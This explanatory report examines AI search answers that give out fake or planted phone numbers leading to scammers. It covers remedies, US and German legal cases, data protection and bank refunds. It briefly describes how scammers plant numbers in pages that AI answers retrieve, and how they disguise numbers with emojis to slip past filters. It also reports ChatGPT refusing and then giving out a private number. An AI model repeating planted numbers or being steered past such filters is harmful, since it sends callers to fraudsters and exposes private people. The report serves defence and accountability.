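Dan Lasker, one of the Dark Sourcery researchers, wants AI firms to recognise the false answers as a "genuine security vulnerability". He argues that companies spend billions protecting their servers, while attackers can now reach customers without touching one. A security fault normally gets an owner, a severity rating and a deadline, whereas a complaint about a bad answer may get none of these.

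Neither Google nor OpenAI agreed. Google ruled the findings "out of scope" for its reward programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" on the grounds that a language model's responses vary from one query to the next, although the researchers had sent documented examples of active scams.

A fault that appears in only some replies is hard to reproduce, but repeated testing can deal with this. Suppose that ChatGPT gives a scam number in 10% of its replies to a question. An engineer who asks once has a 10% chance of seeing the number, but asking 29 times raises the chance of seeing it at least once to 95%. For this kind of fault, it would make more sense to report how often the number appears than to require it to appear on demand.

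Google has a better excuse, though Globes doesn't report that Google offered it. If the company paid for every report of a planted number, someone could plant one, wait for an AI Overview to repeat it and claim the reward. Google could avoid this by paying only for techniques that work against many brands. Dark Sourcery describes one that might qualify. Scammers insert emojis and special characters into their phone numbers to get past filters, but AI systems still read the result as a number. This is closer to a conventional security flaw than a false sentence on a forum is, because engineers could probably fix much of it by converting such text into ordinary digits before the filter runs.

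Google's spam team can act on a report that earns no reward, so a narrow reward programme doesn't mean that Google ignores the problem. Lasker's proposal would be most useful if it gave outsiders a reliable way to reach that team and find out what happened to their reports.

### What Google and OpenAI say they have fixed

In August 2025 Google told The Washington Post that it had "taken action" on several of the fake numbers the reporter had found and was working on "broader improvements" for rarer queries. According to Moneywise, Google later told WIRED that its anti-spam protections are "highly effective" and that it was rolling out updates to its spam detection.

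Google didn't publish an error rate with either statement, so outsiders can't check how well the protections work. They were evidently incomplete in October 2026, when Couch-Friedman wrote that AI Overviews and AI Mode were presenting scam call centres as the official lines of many major travel companies.

OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited for the fake cruise number appeared to be gone. It added that its information can take time to update after someone removes abusive content at the source. This leaves part of the work, removing the fake numbers, to whoever runs the forum or review site.

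David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd told Security Boulevard that AI "can't unlearn bad data", so Google will need a new patch each time. That may be true of numbers a model learned in training, but most planted numbers seem to come from retrieved pages, and Google can drop a page from its index without retraining the model. It is hard, though, to find these pages as quickly as scammers make them.

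### What each remedy would stop

The remedies would stop different sets of wrong numbers from reaching callers. The table shows the likely result of each, based on how the errors arise. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these remedies on phone numbers.

| Remedy | Invented | Misattributed | Outdated | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold numbers from AI answers | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it in the answer, but search results may show it | Stops it in the answer, but search results may show it |
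| Show only numbers from the company's own site | Stops it | Stops most, but may pick the wrong department | Works if the company updates its site | Stops it unless the system trusts a fake or hacked site |
| Use verified business listings | Stops it | Stops most, but may give head office | Works if the business updates its listing | Stops most, unless a scammer gets into the listing |
| Warn before the call | Works if the caller checks | Works if the caller checks | Works if the caller checks | Works if the caller checks, or if the warning identifies a known scam line |

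Showing only numbers from the company's own site would have prevented most of the known cases. The pharmacy's website presumably doesn't list Fernando's mobile number, and Royal Caribbean's doesn't list the scammer's. The rule would change a lot of answers, because most citations in Seer's test were to third parties. Some of those answers would give the same number but cite the company's page instead of a directory. The rule would be weaker for universities and public bodies, because scammers have planted files on their sites. A fake helpline for the institution itself could pass as genuine if it appeared in one of those files.

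Verified listings suit local branches and small firms without a website. They are less suitable for big companies' helplines. Few of the AI-supplied numbers in Seer's test matched the listings, which often seem to give the number for head office rather than the helpline.

Scammers also target listings directly. Google says its systems blocked or removed more than 12 million fake business profiles in a year. The figure does not include fake profiles that stayed up.

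*Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) describes a newer trick in which scammers add AI-generated pictures with fake phone numbers to genuine Google Maps listings. It cites a LinkedIn post by a search specialist who reported more than 150 suspicious pictures. A user of Google's help forum had complained of something similar in May 2026. Two posts are thin evidence of how widespread this is. An AI system that reads only the listing's phone field should not pick up a number in a photo, but a person looking through the photos or a model that reads images could. The forum user also mentioned incorrect phone numbers, so the phone field may not always be safe either.

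Warning users before they call a number leaves the number available. General notices about mistakes have had mixed results in experiments on other questions, but a warning about a phone number could be much more specific. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* describes a feature that already does this for text messages. It detects suspicious patterns in a conversation and lets the user dismiss the warning or report or block the sender. When someone taps a phone number in an AI answer, a similar feature could warn them that the number isn't on the airline's website. Someone who reads the number on a laptop and dials it on another phone wouldn't see the warning.

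A sensible system would probably combine these rules. It would look for the number on the company's own site first, then in a verified listing for a branch or small firm. If neither had one, it would show that it found no number and link to the company's contact page.

Any test should count the people who get no number, because some of them will look elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a number, and AI answers would send ten of them to scammers. A stricter rule cuts this to one but leaves 200 people without a number. If one in 100 of those people then finds a scammer through ordinary search, three people call scammers instead of ten. The rule is still worthwhile, but it prevents seven calls rather than nine.

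### Whether US law protects the AI company

Callers who lose money may want to sue the company whose AI gave them the number. In the United States, the first obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Congressional Research Service explains that this section prevents courts from holding an online service liable as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided, so a search engine can normally list a scammer's page without being liable for its contents.

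Courts have not settled whether an AI answer counts as information from another person. Baughman (2026) argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that it doesn't. Krista Baughman is a lawyer for the activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google over false AI-generated statements, so she has an interest in the outcome. She relies on a case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, where a federal appeals court held that platforms lose protection when they "materially contribute" to creating content. In her view, a model that writes a new accusation does more than contribute, because the accusation didn't exist before.

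She wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230's immunity to the output of generative AI. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* also found the question unresolved in the United States after a German court ruled against Google that year. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarises the work of the lawyer Graham Ryan, who predicts that courts won't extend the immunity to AI systems that materially contribute to content.

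This argument is weaker for planted numbers, because the false information existed before the AI system repeated it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) says that immunity "often survives" when AI extracts quotes or snippets as a search engine does. Copying a phone number from a web page is similar. US law may therefore protect AI companies more when they repeat planted numbers, which are the most likely to cost callers money, than when they invent numbers that turn out to belong to strangers.

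The wording of the answer could change this. If a scam page listed a number and the model added that customers commonly use it, a caller could argue that the company's own system supplied the false assurance. American Action Forum makes the related point that AI search in general is neither a mere distributor of other people's content nor a full author.

Baughman also warns that immunity would leave victims with nobody to sue, because no human wrote the false claim. A planted number has a human author, but suing an unidentified scammer rarely helps. By contrast, the legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that liability is hard to justify when a company has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. That defence wouldn't apply when a user just asked for an airline's number. Miers also expects that generative AI will eventually need its own form of immunity.

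Even where Section 230 applies, it may no longer end a case as early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the law is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Mike Masnick's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (Techdirt, 2026). Masnick objects that the law was valuable mainly because it got baseless cases dismissed quickly. A company that has to defend a case for longer may have more reason to settle, even if it would have won.

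### The American lawsuits over false answers

The best-known case over an AI Overview is Wolf River Electric v. Google. The Minnesota solar company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, though the state had never sued it. Wolf River filed its case in March 2025, one of at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over about two years, PPC Land reports. The company says the pages Google cited for the accusation didn't contain it, according to Baughman.

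Starbuck's case is also going ahead, because on July 24 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused Google's request to dismiss it (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). The ruling doesn't mean that Google is liable. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left several novel questions open, including one about Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately biased its model against him. Starbuck says he learned this from the chatbot, and the judge declined to rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the AI could review and understand its own programming.

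Both are defamation cases, which concern harm to the reputation of the person or company described. A caller who paid a fake airline agent has lost money instead, and would probably have to argue that Google was negligent. That would require showing what the answer said, that Google owed callers reasonable care, and that the answer caused the loss. Rivlin could name his search words, but his bank reversed charges, so he may have little left to claim.

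Such claims may still succeed. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many of the first disputes over conversational AI rest on legal theories that don't depend on Section 230.

The law is clearer when a company's own chatbot misleads its customers. Consumer NZ cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from "a static page or a chatbot". By the same logic, an airline whose chatbot gave out a scam number would struggle to blame the software. Google's position is different because it answers questions about other companies.

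Platforms may also be losing some legal protection for scam adverts. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter write that, after a California federal court's March 2026 decision in Bouck v. Meta, Section 230 may not cover adverts that a platform's own AI tools produced. This would not apply to adverts that scammers wrote without those tools.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further than any American one. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in AI Overviews, PPC Land reports. The overviews had described the companies as running a fraud scheme, luring customers into subscriptions and being unreachable by phone. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

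The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because each one arranges material into a new, self-contained answer, and only Google controls the system that produces it. Some of the claims also didn't appear on any of the pages the overview cited. German courts have long been lenient towards search engines because people can't use the internet without them, but the judges didn't think people needed AI Overviews in the same way.

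Google argued that EU law should treat it as a hosting service. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, generally exempts hosts from liability for what users post if they don't know it is illegal or remove it once they do. The court replied that the act lets courts order a company to stop a violation, and that Google wasn't a passive host of text its own AI had written. It also rejected the argument that links and an AI label give readers enough warning. The court found that the EU's AI Act didn't help Google either, because it only adds a way to complain to a regulator.

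Much of this reasoning would apply to a planted phone number. Google would still control the system and present the number in its own answer, and a label would not excuse it. But the claim would appear on the scammer's page, so Google could argue that it only repeated what someone else wrote. An invented or misattributed number is closer to the facts of the Munich case. Even then, the ruling protects the companies that the false statements were about, so a caller who lost money would need another legal basis.

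The ruling is a preliminary injunction and may not last. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that Google plans to appeal. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected a similar request from plastic surgeons because it found the overview accurate when read in full, though it accepted that Google could be liable for a false one.

The case is also one example of what can happen when someone reports an error to Google. The publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal letter on February 2. Google replied from its complaints address that it couldn't process the complaint and directed them to an online form, which they used. On February 10 a search still produced much the same claims, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Many people could call a scam number that stayed up for three weeks.

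### When the number belongs to a private person

People who get calls meant for a company have a different claim in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and lets people ask for false data about them to be corrected or erased. A private mobile number is personal data if it can be linked to its owner. Fernando could argue that an answer that gives his number as a pharmacy's is inaccurate data about him. Google could reply that the model holds no record of him and that the answer doesn't name him. A regulator would have to decide whether that is a sufficient defence when he keeps getting the calls.

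The right to have a phone number blocked helps little if nobody answers the request. Solipsys' *AI Doxxing* reproduces a complaint from a person whose number Gemini and AI Overviews were giving out. The person had sent Google an official privacy request to block the number but received no response, and was still getting calls every day.

Blocking a number just before the AI shows it can also fail. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* reports that when journalists tried to repeat Meira Gilbert's search for a colleague's private number, ChatGPT first refused and then provided it. In Daniel Abraham's case, checking with the company would have been enough, because PayBox confirmed that it has no WhatsApp support line.

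Data protection law doesn't help someone who calls a planted number, because the scammer wants the number to be public and won't ask Google to remove it.

### Who pays when the caller approved the charge

For most callers, getting a refund from the bank is more realistic than suing Google. Whether they get one often depends on whether they authorised the payment. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, and other rules protect people against electronic transfers they didn't authorise. Someone who approves a payment because a scammer lied about their identity has less protection.

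Rivlin had agreed to the first payment but not to the two that followed, so a bank could easily treat the first differently from the others.

Hannon was fortunate that American Express blocked her charge even though she had signed for it. If Couch-Friedman is right that refunds after these calls are becoming less frequent, callers are paying more of the cost and banks less. The search company that displayed the number pays nothing in either case.

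Britain has put more of the cost on banks. Since October 2024 they have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom a scammer tricked into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close scammers' accounts. The rule doesn't cover card payments or transfers abroad, so it wouldn't have helped Rivlin or Hannon.

In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would require an online platform to compensate banks that have refunded fraud victims if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. For planted phone numbers, liability would depend largely on whether an AI answer counts as content on a platform, and on whether a report like the one OpenAI closed is enough to show that the company knew.

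Callers who reach a fake helpline can limit the harm by acting quickly. Google's *How to spot scams, and what to do if you encounter one* recommends changing passwords, contacting the bank to stop further payments and turning on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It also suggests using virtual card numbers for online shopping, which hide the real card number from the seller. Someone who has paid a fake helpline with a virtual number can cancel that number without replacing the card, but the bank still decides whether to return the money.
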